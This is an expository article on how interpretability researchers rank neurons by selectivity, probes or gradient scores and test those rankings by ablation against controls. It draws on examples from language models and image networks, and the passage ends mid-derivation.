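# Testing whether highly ranked neurons matter: ablation and its controls

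## Neurons, selectivity and ablation: the basic ideas

A neural network computes its output through a very large number of intermediate values, which researchers call neurons. Interpretability research, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, often begins by examining what individual neurons respond to. A researcher might rank every neuron in a language model by how much more strongly it responds to French text than to other text, then call the highest-ranked ones the model's French neurons. The same procedure works for an image network and pictures of beds.

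A list like this records how neurons respond, but not whether the model would handle French any worse without the ones at the top. To find out, researchers remove those neurons (called ablation), measure how far the model's performance drops, and compare that with the drop after removing other neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, identified the 0.1% of neurons most selective for each of 46 tasks in six language models, and removed them to see which tasks the models then did worse on.

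### One neuron in one layer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. In most research on language models, "neurons" are the hidden values in the feed-forward block.

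Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the feed-forward block in a form that isolates each neuron. Let $x$ be the vector that arrives at the block. Neuron $u$ has a vector of incoming weights, $w_{\text{in},u}$, and its activation is

$$n_u = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in},u})$$

where $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron also has a vector of outgoing weights, $w_{\text{out},u}$, which is as long as $x$. The block's output is a sum over all its neurons,

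$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_u n_u \, w_{\text{out},u}$$

and the layer adds this sum to $x$. So the input sets a single number, and that number fixes how much of a constant vector goes into what later layers receive. A neuron with outgoing weights (0.5, −1, 0) and an activation of 2 adds (1, −2, 0) to the residual stream. With an activation of 0 it adds nothing.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) compares a feed-forward layer to a memory. Each neuron's incoming weights are a key to match against the input, and its outgoing weights are the value stored under that key. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) also uses the shorthand that a neuron "reads" from the residual stream and "writes" back to it.

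Many recent models have a gated version of the block, in which each neuron has two incoming weight vectors and the activation is the product of two values computed separately from $x$. The same definition still applies, and in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) a neuron is one scalar that multiplies one row of the output matrix. Other work uses the word differently. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) apply it to a single dimension of the output of any component. In convolutional image networks, a neuron, or unit, usually means a whole feature map, which contains the responses of one filter across all positions in the image.

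Ferrando and colleagues give a reason to study single neurons, even though the network works with whole vectors. Without $g$, one could rotate the hidden vector in any way and undo the rotation in the next matrix, and the output would stay the same, so no individual coordinate would be special. Because $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, that freedom disappears. This makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own, but doesn't guarantee that they do.

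### Features, selectivity and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a person can recognise, such as being in French. Researchers have not agreed on one definition, and some papers instead use the word for part of the model, either a neuron or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons).

Selectivity is how much more a neuron responds to one kind of input than to others. The simplest measure is a difference of averages:

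$$s_u = \text{mean of } n_u \text{ on French text} - \text{mean of } n_u \text{ on other text}$$

A neuron that averages 1.8 on French and 0.2 on everything else has a selectivity of 1.6 for French.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, for example French text and chess notation. It can still rank first for French if the ranking data contain no chess. Ambiguous words make such neurons harder to recognise. A neuron that fires on *match* meaning either a contest or a stick for lighting fires may be responding to the word, which is a single feature. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separates neurons that respond to one sense of a word (sense-selective) from neurons that don't distinguish between its senses (sense-blind). Removing the sense-blind neurons for *match* damaged the model's handling of both senses equally, while removing the sense-selective ones was 5.5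 times more targeted.

### Ablation, necessity, sufficiency and circuits

To ablate a neuron is to replace its activation with a value that no longer depends on the current input in the normal way, such as zero or the neuron's average, and then let the rest of the network run as usual. If $m$ is some measure of performance, the causal effect of the neuron is

$$\text{effect}_u = m(\text{intact model}) - m(\text{model with } n_u \text{ replaced})$$

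Later layers recompute their values after the replacement, so the difference includes the neuron's effects through those layers. A researcher who zeroes the French neurons and finds that the model now makes mistakes in French has measured such an effect. Ablation can damage some abilities more than others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, models without their language-selective neurons largely kept their ability to reason but made errors of syntax and word form.

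Researchers mostly ablate neurons in sets, because one neuron is a very small part of a large model. One of the models in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) has 8,960 neurons per layer and 250,880 in all. The median effect of removing a single neuron on the model's prediction error over its own reasoning text was about a quarter of the smallest effect the experiment could distinguish from rounding noise. Adding up single effects didn't help either. Removing a whole group of 100 neurons did harm in 90% of the 50 groups tested, yet the sum of the members' separate effects had the opposite sign in all 50.

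Ablation tests whether neurons are necessary for a behaviour, meaning that removing them breaks it. To test whether neurons are sufficient, meaning that they can produce or sustain the behaviour, researchers set their activations to chosen values and see whether it appears. For example, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) sets the neurons for one language to their average activation on other languages, sets the neurons for a second language to their average activation on that language, and checks which language the model produces.

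Both properties come in degrees. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives a clear example in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, chooses between two names to complete a sentence. The components tested were directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from the activations, but the same reasoning applies to neurons. Removing a direction selective for one name cut the model's margin for the right answer by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts (a logit is a token's raw score before conversion to a probability). Removing the top five directions together lowered the average margin only from 3.71 to 3.47, and the model still got 98.4% of the prompts right. This suggests that the directions contributed to the behaviour but that the model could do the task without them.

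Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that ablation shows necessity only in a limited sense. It disables a neuron in a network that learned its other weights with that neuron present. A drop in performance therefore shows that this trained network depends on the neuron, but not whether another network could have learned the task without such a neuron.

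A circuit is a set of components and the connections among them that together carry out an identified computation. For example, a circuit might consist of early neurons that respond to French words, an attention head that carries their signal to the end of the text, and late neurons that raise the scores of French continuations. A list of neurons doesn't include connections, so it is not a circuit even if it passes an ablation test.

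### What drives a neuron and what it drives

The selectivity score $s_u$ depends on the neuron only through its activation $n_u$, so it does not include the neuron's outgoing weights. Suppose we set the outgoing weights of a trained transformer's most French-selective neuron to zero. Its activation on any given text would stay the same, because its output reaches only later layers. The neuron would still rank first, but ablating it would change nothing.

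Training is unlikely to produce a neuron quite like that, but the example shows that a phrase like "French neuron" conflates two things: how the input affects the neuron and how the neuron affects the output. A selectivity ranking describes the first, and ablation tests the second. A top rank therefore makes a neuron a candidate, which is also the term *From Correlation to Cause* uses for what its selectivity stage finds. Sajjad and colleagues likewise note in their survey that methods for finding neurons by the concepts they encode do not by themselves show how much those neurons matter to the model's performance.

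What a neuron detects and what it writes are related in real models, but how closely has to be measured. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared the incoming and outgoing weights of individual neurons and found that in a large proportion of them, the outgoing vector lies close to a direction that the neuron detects. For these neurons, what they respond to is a reasonable first guess at what they affect. Other neurons write to directions unrelated to what they detect, and a selectivity score does not distinguish between the two kinds.

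*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a mismatch between what activates a component and how the component affects the model's output. The component activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it turned the model's text towards war. Both facts are needed to see that it promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

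They also tested the point more broadly, on neurons and on sparse-autoencoder directions. They wrote one set of descriptions from the inputs that activate a component and another from its effect on output. In the first test, a language model used each description to write sentences that should activate the component and sentences that should not. For the neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, the input-based descriptions passed 85.6% of the time and the two kinds of output-based description 71.2% and 74%. In the second test, a judge model used the descriptions to pick which of three generated texts came from amplifying the component, and the output-based descriptions generally did better. Together, the results show that a good account of what activates a neuron can be a poor account of its effects. The evidence about effects comes from amplification, with a language model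 as judge, so it doesn't show what removing the same neurons would do.

A component can also affect a model's output without being selective for any simple kind of input. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a component that makes a model produce words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. A ranking by selectivity would probably miss it.

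### From single cells to the sentiment neuron

The habit of describing a network by the preferences of its neurons comes from neuroscience, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, and so does the word selectivity. In the best-known episode, in 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been recording for hours from one cell in a cat's visual cortex. When they slid a black dot into their instrument, "the cell went off like a machine gun", as *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel. They later showed that most neurons in this area respond to a bar at a preferred orientation in one region of the visual field, a result that *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* describes in detail. By about 1969, the idea that one cell represents one thing was familiar enough for Jerry Lettvin to joke about a "grandmother cell", which would respond only to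 its owner's grandmother.

Ablation, too, has precedents in neuroscience. Many early findings about what different brain regions do came from patients with damage to particular regions, as *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) recounts.

The best-known single neuron in deep learning is the sentiment neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design that processes text step by step, to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096. The network generated favourable reviews when the researchers held the unit at a positive value,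 and mostly unfavourable ones when they held it at a negative value.

The classification result concerns what the unit responds to. The generation result is good evidence of sufficiency because it comes from an intervention. Neither result tests whether the unit is necessary. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the unit in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, and a sentiment classifier got only marginally worse.

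### The order of a test

A test of a ranked list of neurons has four steps.

1. Rank the neurons on one part of the data, and decide how many from the top of the list count as candidates before measuring any effects.
2. Ablate the candidates and measure the damage on held-out data, meaning data that played no part in choosing them. In a model with 250,880 neurons the top 0.1% is about 250, and some of those may owe their place to accidents of the particular texts in the sample.
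3. Ablate the same number of control neurons and compare. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, set the top of a ranking against the bottom, on the hypothesis that losing the most important neurons should hurt more than losing the least important. Other controls are random neurons from the same layers and neurons that fire equally often. The raw size of an effect means little without them. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* the absolute effects were tiny, and what made them informative was that removing sense-selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as removing matched or random groups. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters the ratio fell to between 1.2 and 2.1.
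4. Interpret the difference, with an eye to what else got worse. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, removing the neurons selective for one language task cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%, which is hard to put down to general damage. A drop of the same size everywhere would have suggested a model that was simply broken. No drop at all is harder to read, because other neurons may do the same job as the ones removed.

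## How neurons are ranked, and what a rank measures

Researchers rank neurons by a score, which is a single number computed for each neuron. Most scores use only the neuron's activations and the labels of the inputs. Gradient-based scores also depend on the part of the network after the neuron, so they estimate something closer to an ablation effect. The choice of score matters because two reasonable scores can put quite different neurons at the top.

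### Scores computed from activations

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience. They average a neuron's activation over the inputs of each class and find the class with the highest mean. If $\mu_{\max}$ is that mean and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over all the other classes, then

$$\text{index}_u = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

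A neuron whose activation averages 6 on pictures of beds and 2 on everything else has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. An index of 0 means the average is the same for every class, and an index of 1 means the neuron is active for only one class.

Because of the division, the index depends only on the ratio of the two means. A neuron with means of 0.006 and 0.002 also gets 0.5, although it barely responds to anything. A neuron that never fires would give zero divided by zero. Morcos and colleagues set its index to 0, and *Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022) adds a small constant to the denominator for such cases. The formula also assumes that activations are never negative. Many language models use a nonlinearity that lets some negative values through, and in those models a neuron with means of 1 and −0.9 would get an index of 19.

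The difference of class means, which the previous section used for French text, leaves out the division. The neuron with means of 6 and 2 now scores 4, and the nearly silent one scores 0.004. But neurons with large activations get large differences whatever they respond to. For probes, Sajjad and colleagues suggest subtracting each neuron's average and dividing by its standard deviation, because the spread of activations varies greatly between layers. The same correction would work here.

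Both scores favour neurons that prefer a single class. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the label, whichever classes it separates:

$$I(n_u; z) = \sum_{n, z} p(n, z) \log_2 \frac{p(n, z)}{p(n)\,p(z)}$$

where $z$ is the label and $n$ runs over ranges of activation. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. One neuron fires on every input from five of them, always at the same strength, and never on the other five. Another fires on every input from one class and on nothing else. The five-class neuron carries 1 bit of information about the label and the one-class neuron only 0.47 bits, but their selectivity indices are 0.38 and 1. So the two scores rank this pair in opposite orders. Something similar happens in trained networks. When Morcos and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, the feature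 maps of their image networks became less class-selective and their mutual information went up.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several such scores on the image network AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. One score was precision, the share of a unit's most strongly activating images that belong to a single class. Its correlation with the selectivity index was only 0.38. One unit had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its most strongly activating images was orangutans, at 14%. Calling it a maypole unit because of its index would be fairly arbitrary.

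### Scores taken from a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from a network's activations. A linear probe for French computes

$$\hat{z} = \sigma\Big(\sum_u w_u n_u + b\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, and the score of neuron $u$ is the size of its weight, $|w_u|$.

The probe fits all its weights together, so each one depends on which other neurons are available. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, and when two neurons are near-copies of each other, how the probe divides weight between them depends on the type of penalty. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, can leave one copy with all the weight and the other with none, while an L2 penalty, on the sum of the squares, tends to split the weight between them. A neuron can therefore rank near the bottom under an L1 penalty and still carry as much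 information about French as the one at the top.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) shows how much information such a list can leave out. An L1 probe selected between 53 and 92 of 9,216 neurons for recognising machine-written text. A second probe had access to all 9,216. For five of the six text generators, replacing the selected neurons with their averages did not hurt the second probe appreciably more than replacing random neurons. For the sixth, accuracy fell by 1.06 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for random sets. Thousands of lower-ranked neurons therefore carried much the same information, although this ablation inside a probe did not test the effect on BERT's own output.

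The contrast set, meaning the examples without the feature, matters as much as the penalty. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search for neurons that respond to politicians. The top neuron may respond to anything political if the data contain only people's names, or to any person if the other examples are random tokens. Gurnee and colleagues train probes that use at most $k$ neurons and check precision and recall on held-out data. High precision with low recall can mean that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is French.

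### Why a good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often judge a ranking by giving a probe only the top $k$ neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argue that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They compared three ranking methods, mainly in multilingual BERT, where they treated the 768 dimensions of a layer's output as neurons. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute (such as tense or gender) and layer.

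- Linear trains a linear probe and sorts neurons by the average size of their weights.
- Gaussian assumes that activations follow a bell curve for each value of the attribute. It builds the list greedily, each time adding the neuron that most improves the resulting classifier.
- Probeless trains no classifier. If $q(z)$ is the average activation vector for words with value $z$, it sorts neurons by $r = \sum_{z,z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$, which for two values amounts to the difference of class means.

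They used each list in its original and reversed order and added a random order, for seven rankings in total. They tested each ranking with both the Linear and the Gaussian classifier, using up to 150 neurons. If accuracy depended only on the ranking, every list in its original order would give higher accuracy than the random order, and the random order would give higher accuracy than every reversed list, with either classifier. This pattern held in almost half of the 156 settings.

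In the other settings, the choice of classifier sometimes mattered more than the choice of neurons. The Gaussian classifier with a random or even a reversed list sometimes beat the Linear classifier with its own best list. Grammatical information is spread over many of the 768 neurons, so a reversed list still contains some of it, and a classifier that extracts more from each neuron can make up for a worse selection. The Gaussian classifier was also memorising. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label, so that grammatical information couldn't help, and measured how well the classifiers learned those labels. The gap between accuracy on real labels and on random ones was smaller for Gaussian, so part of its success came from remembering which word had which label. Most of the part-of-speech settings showed this pattern, and a large share of the words in those settings are function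 words from a small fixed set.

Where few neurons were informative and also had bell-shaped activations, the Gaussian classifier failed, sometimes doing worse than always guessing the most common label. In those cases, the Linear classifier with a random or reversed list of neurons beat the Gaussian classifier with its best list.

With the classifier held fixed, neurons taken in ranked order still did significantly better than neurons taken in random order, and random order did better than reversed order. Comparing rankings is therefore informative as long as the same classifier is used for both. On small sets of neurons, the Linear classifier did better with the Gaussian classifier's ranking than with its own.

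*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), which covers the detection of false statements by language models, found that randomly chosen sets of neurons reached AUROC values between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. High accuracy from top-ranked neurons would therefore mean little without a comparison to random sets.

### Encoded information and used information

Probing accuracy, however well controlled, shows only that information is encoded, meaning that an outside classifier can recover it. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model uses that information by changing the selected neurons and then running the later layers. They did this in English, Spanish and French.

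First they set neurons to zero. In most settings they could remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's error rate. After they removed 600 to 700, the model made many errors, but these were mostly nonsensical punctuation. The three rankings hardly differed, and in some settings removing neurons from the bottom of a list gave better results than removing them from the top.

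Next they shifted the neurons towards another value of the attribute. To turn a masculine word into a feminine one, they added to each selected neuron

$$\alpha_u \,\big(q_u(\text{feminine}) - q_u(\text{masculine})\big)$$

with $\alpha_u$ falling from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. The result they hoped for was the right word in the wrong form, as when "makes" becomes "made", and they counted these cases separately from other errors. With the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting produced errors on 49% of predictions, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong form. Zeroing the same 50 neurons gave 1% and 0%.

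Different rankings were best for probing and for shifting. Gaussian had given the highest probing accuracy on small sets of neurons, but in the 24 settings that Antverg and Belinkov report for multilingual BERT, it never produced the most errors in which the model predicted the right word in the wrong form. Probeless produced the most in 19 settings and Linear in 5. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Linear and Probeless were closer to each other and Gaussian was again behind. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but that the two are not the same.

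That conclusion seems right, but Probeless wins partly because of how the test works. The shift moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference, so its top neurons move furthest. Antverg and Belinkov themselves warn, and *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) repeats, that a ranking can look unreasonably good when the evaluation method resembles the method that produced it. The shifts were also large, up to eight times the gap between the class means. They show that later layers respond to these neurons, but not that the model depends on them in normal operation.

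Because there is no benchmark for neuron rankings, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* scores each method by how compatible its neurons are with those that other methods find. But methods that share a bias will also agree. It seems better to run one causal test on every method's neurons, as *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does for eight scoring methods, using the same interventions and thresholds.

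### Scores that estimate an ablation effect

Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity was a poor predictor of ablation damage in image networks. A gradient-based score brings in the rest of the network, which the scores so far leave out. The gradient $\partial m / \partial n_u$ is the rate at which the performance measure $m$ changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. If that rate stayed constant all the way down to zero, then zeroing the neuron would lower $m$ by

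$$m(n_u) - m(0) \approx n_u \frac{\partial m}{\partial n_u}$$

Multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient approximates the ablation effect from the previous section. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, for example, has an estimated effect of 0.6. This score takes little compute, because one backward pass gives the gradients for every neuron, whereas exact ablation needs a separate run for each. But as Sajjad and colleagues point out, the score doesn't show what the neuron responds to.

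The approximation fails when the gradient changes as the activation falls to zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes the problem of saturation. Suppose the output equals a neuron's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the score, activation times gradient, is also zero, but removing the neuron would lower the output from 1 to 0. The score can also be too high. Suppose instead that the output is zero until the activation passes 1, then rises by the same amount as the activation. An activation of 1.1 gets a score of 1.1, but removing the neuron would lower the output by only 0.1.

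Dhamdhere and colleagues propose a score called conductance, which adds up small changes along a path. They start from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the real input. With $\alpha$ for the position on that line and $F$ for the output, their formula for neuron $u$ amounts to

$$\text{Cond}_u = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial n_u} \, \frac{d n_u}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

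At each point, the formula multiplies the effect of a small change in the neuron by the neuron's actual change. In the saturation example, this correctly gives 1. The conductances across a whole layer add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. An earlier score, internal influence, integrates $\partial F/\partial n_u$ alone. Without the second factor, it can have the wrong sign, because a neuron that would raise the output if it increased may have decreased.

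To compare the scores, they removed filters one at a time and recorded how much the predicted label's score fell. They did this for 100 images in an object recognition network, using the ten top-scoring filters for each image. They also did it for 100 sentences in a sentiment network with 256 filters. The table gives the correlation between each score and this ablation effect.

| Score | Object recognition | Sentiment |
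|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The low figures for activation mean that how strongly a neuron fires is nearly unrelated to how much removing it matters, even for a single input. In networks where activations can't be negative, a strongly active neuron has a positive activation whether it raises or lowers the output.

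The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because the test compares activation times gradient with nearly the same quantity. As Dhamdhere and colleagues note, removing one filter is close to computing a gradient with one large step. The sentiment network is also shallow, with only a layer of ten neurons between the filters and the output, so the gradient can change only a little. The result shows that the shortcut works for single removals in that network, but not that activation times gradient is the best measure of importance in general, or that its scores can be added to predict the effect of removing a hundred neurons together.

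The order was reversed in a different test, in which Dhamdhere and colleagues used each score to pick filters for a small image classifier, over four sets of five labels. With five filters, conductance gave 68.9% accuracy and activation times gradient gave 56.9%. With twenty, they gave 87.8% and 84.4%. This test measures encoded information, so it isn't a better guide to ablation damage, but it doesn't favour activation times gradient by construction.

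### Noise at the top of the list

The selectivity index is especially open to accidents of the sample. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a neuron fires on just two inputs in the sample, for reasons that have nothing to do with class. Whatever class the first input belongs to, there is a one-in-ten chance that the second belongs to it too. If it does, the mean for all other classes is zero and the index is a perfect 1. For a neuron that fires on $k$ inputs, with $C$ equally common classes, the chance is

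$$P(\text{index} = 1) = \left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{k-1}$$

When $k = 1$, the chance is 1, so every neuron that fires exactly once gets a perfect score. Gale and colleagues make the same point with a constructed unit that is active for a single image.

In a large model, neurons that have a perfect index by luck can fill the whole list. Suppose that 1% of the 250,880 neurons in the model from the previous section, about 2,500, fire on exactly two inputs. About 250 of these will have a perfect index by luck, enough to fill the top 0.1%. A neuron that does respond to one class, with a mean activation of 0.8 there and 0.02 elsewhere, has an index of 0.95 and is left off the list. The difference of class means would separate them easily. If each class has 100 inputs and the lucky neurons have activations of 1 when they fire, their difference is 0.02, compared with 0.78 for the neuron that responds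 to the class.

A related problem occurs in AlexNet. Gale and colleagues took the unit with the highest index in each of three hidden layers and looked at the 100 images that activated it most. The indices were 0.94, 0.93 and 0.75, but only 11%, 1% and 5% of those images belonged to the class in question. They explain that many images don't activate a unit at all, and that the index depends heavily on how many images do. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

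The simplest precaution is to drop every neuron that fires on fewer than some minimum number of inputs. The formula gives a lower bound for that minimum. With 250,880 neurons and ten classes, requiring at least seven firings brings the expected number of perfect scores by luck below one, even if every neuron fired only seven times. With only two classes, such as French and other text, the requirement rises to 19 firings. The real minimum should be higher, because luck also produces near-perfect scores. If all those neurons fired seven times at random over ten classes, about 16 would have six of the seven firings in one class, for an index of 0.96. Firings should also come from separate documents, since ten neighbouring words in one French article provide much less independent evidence than ten words from different articles.

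Even with a minimum count, the top of a long list tends to include selective neurons that scored high partly by chance. To check for this, the researcher computes the scores again on a fresh sample and sees whether the order holds. Some overlap between the two lists is expected by chance. Antverg and Belinkov calculate that two random sets of 100 neurons from 768 share 13 on average, while their Probeless lists for grammatical number in Spanish and in French shared 70. A sample from a different source is a harder test. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) found that when the text corpus changed, selections by attribution methods, which include gradient-based scores, were less stable than others. If the researcher uses the fresh sample to drop neurons from the list, that sample becomes part of the selection, and the ablation needs separate data.

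Fixing the length of the list in advance matters because the result can depend on it. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) used neurons to detect factual errors by language models, and compared the top 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 256 neurons with 250 random sets from the same layers. On one set of trivia questions, the top neurons beat the random average at every length in all three models. On other data, they beat it only up to 64 neurons in Mistral, only up to 128 in Llama, and at no length in Qwen. A researcher who chose the length after seeing these results could have presented the Mistral ranking as a success or a failure. These results are about detection, but a researcher running an ablation experiment could likewise keep lengthening the list until removing the neurons has an effect.

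## Why a highly selective neuron may not matter to the output

Consider a classifier that has two neurons and sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 on every A and 0 on every B, which gives it a selectivity index of 1. Neuron 2 has an activation of 3 on every A and 2 on every B, so its index is only 0.2. Their outgoing weights are 0 and 2, and the network adds a constant (a bias) of −5:

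$$\text{score} = 0 \cdot n_1 + 2 \cdot n_2 - 5$$

A positive score means A and a negative score means B.

| | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 set to zero | −5 | −5 |

The intact network gets every input right. Neuron 1 ranks first, but setting it to zero changes nothing. Setting neuron 2 to zero makes the network answer B to everything, so it gets every A wrong.

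Both neurons' activations are 1 higher on A than on B. Neuron 1 has the higher index because neuron 2 is also active on B, and the index divides by total activity. The bias cancels that shared activity, so it doesn't affect the intact network's answers. Each neuron's contribution to separating the classes in the output is its difference in activation times its outgoing weight, which is 2 for neuron 2 and 0 for neuron 1.

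An outgoing weight of exactly zero is an extreme case. If neuron 1 had a weight of 0.5 instead, class A would score 1.5 with the neuron and 1 without it. Removing the neuron would cut the score by a third without changing any answer. A selective neuron can therefore contribute to the output without affecting accuracy. It can also look unimportant because other neurons do the same job.

### Selectivity and damage in image networks

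In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others in trained networks. They used a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. They computed each unit's class selectivity index, set the unit to zero, and measured how much the network's error on test images increased.

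They compared the two orderings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if removing a more selective unit always does more damage, 0 if there is no relationship, and −1 if the order is reversed. The correlation was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network. Removing highly selective units from the ImageNet network also did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information gave similar results.

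The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 depends a lot on depth. Morcos and colleagues found that removing units did more damage in early layers, and that selectivity was higher in later layers. Those differences alone would produce a negative correlation across the whole network, even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. Within individual layers, however, the correlation was negative in the early ones and roughly zero in the later ones, so depth doesn't fully explain the result. The network-wide figure of −0.428 is therefore a poor guide to what to expect from a unit near the output.

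Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might be harmful, partly because batch normalisation, which usually improves networks, makes units less selective. Their ablation results don't show this, because a negative correlation between selectivity and importance means only that selective units mattered less than others. Removing a harmful unit would improve the network. They also tested selectivity only for classes, and warned that selectivity for simpler features might behave differently. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, cite a 2018 experiment by Ukita that found such a difference. Removing units with a strong preference for edges at one orientation hurt accuracy more than removing units with a weak preference.

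The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports a similar neuroscience result in mice, which detected a visual pattern equally well whether researchers stimulated the neurons tuned to it or a random set.

### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a selective unit's effect. For example, they removed a unit that responds to beds from a late layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15.

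Both results hold because the test set has the same number of images for every class, which makes the overall drop the average of the 365 class drops:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{365} \sum_{c=1}^{365} \Delta_c$$

Together, the losses on youth hostels and bedrooms lower the average by 38/365, or about 0.1 of a point. Even a unit whose removal took one class from 50% to zero and left the others unchanged would lower it by only 0.14 points. Some classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed, which offsets part of the loss. A measure that averages over hundreds of classes therefore shows little of what a specialised unit does.

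Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In the same layer as the bed unit, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. Since they chose these units by how much accuracy fell, this shows that a few units can matter a great deal to one class, but not that a selectivity ranking would have found them.

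In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of the network from different starting points. On three of them, they fitted a classifier that used a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes to predict which class its removal would harm most. On the other two networks, the prediction was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses. This is good evidence that what a unit responds to helps predict which class its removal will harm most, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

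Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that ablating more selective units reduces overall accuracy less. So the disagreement is mainly about which effect to measure. For a claim like "this unit detects beds for the network", the effect on classes with beds seems clearly more relevant than an average that includes classes like airports and waterfalls.

### The worst-hit class as a measure

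Zhou and colleagues summarise each unit by the drop in its worst-hit class. This has a bias, because a researcher finds the worst of 365 classes only after seeing the results. Suppose that removing a unit has no systematic effect on any class, but tips a share $f$ of images from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with equal probability. If each class has $m$ test images, the change in a class's accuracy has a standard deviation of

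$$\sqrt{f/m}$$

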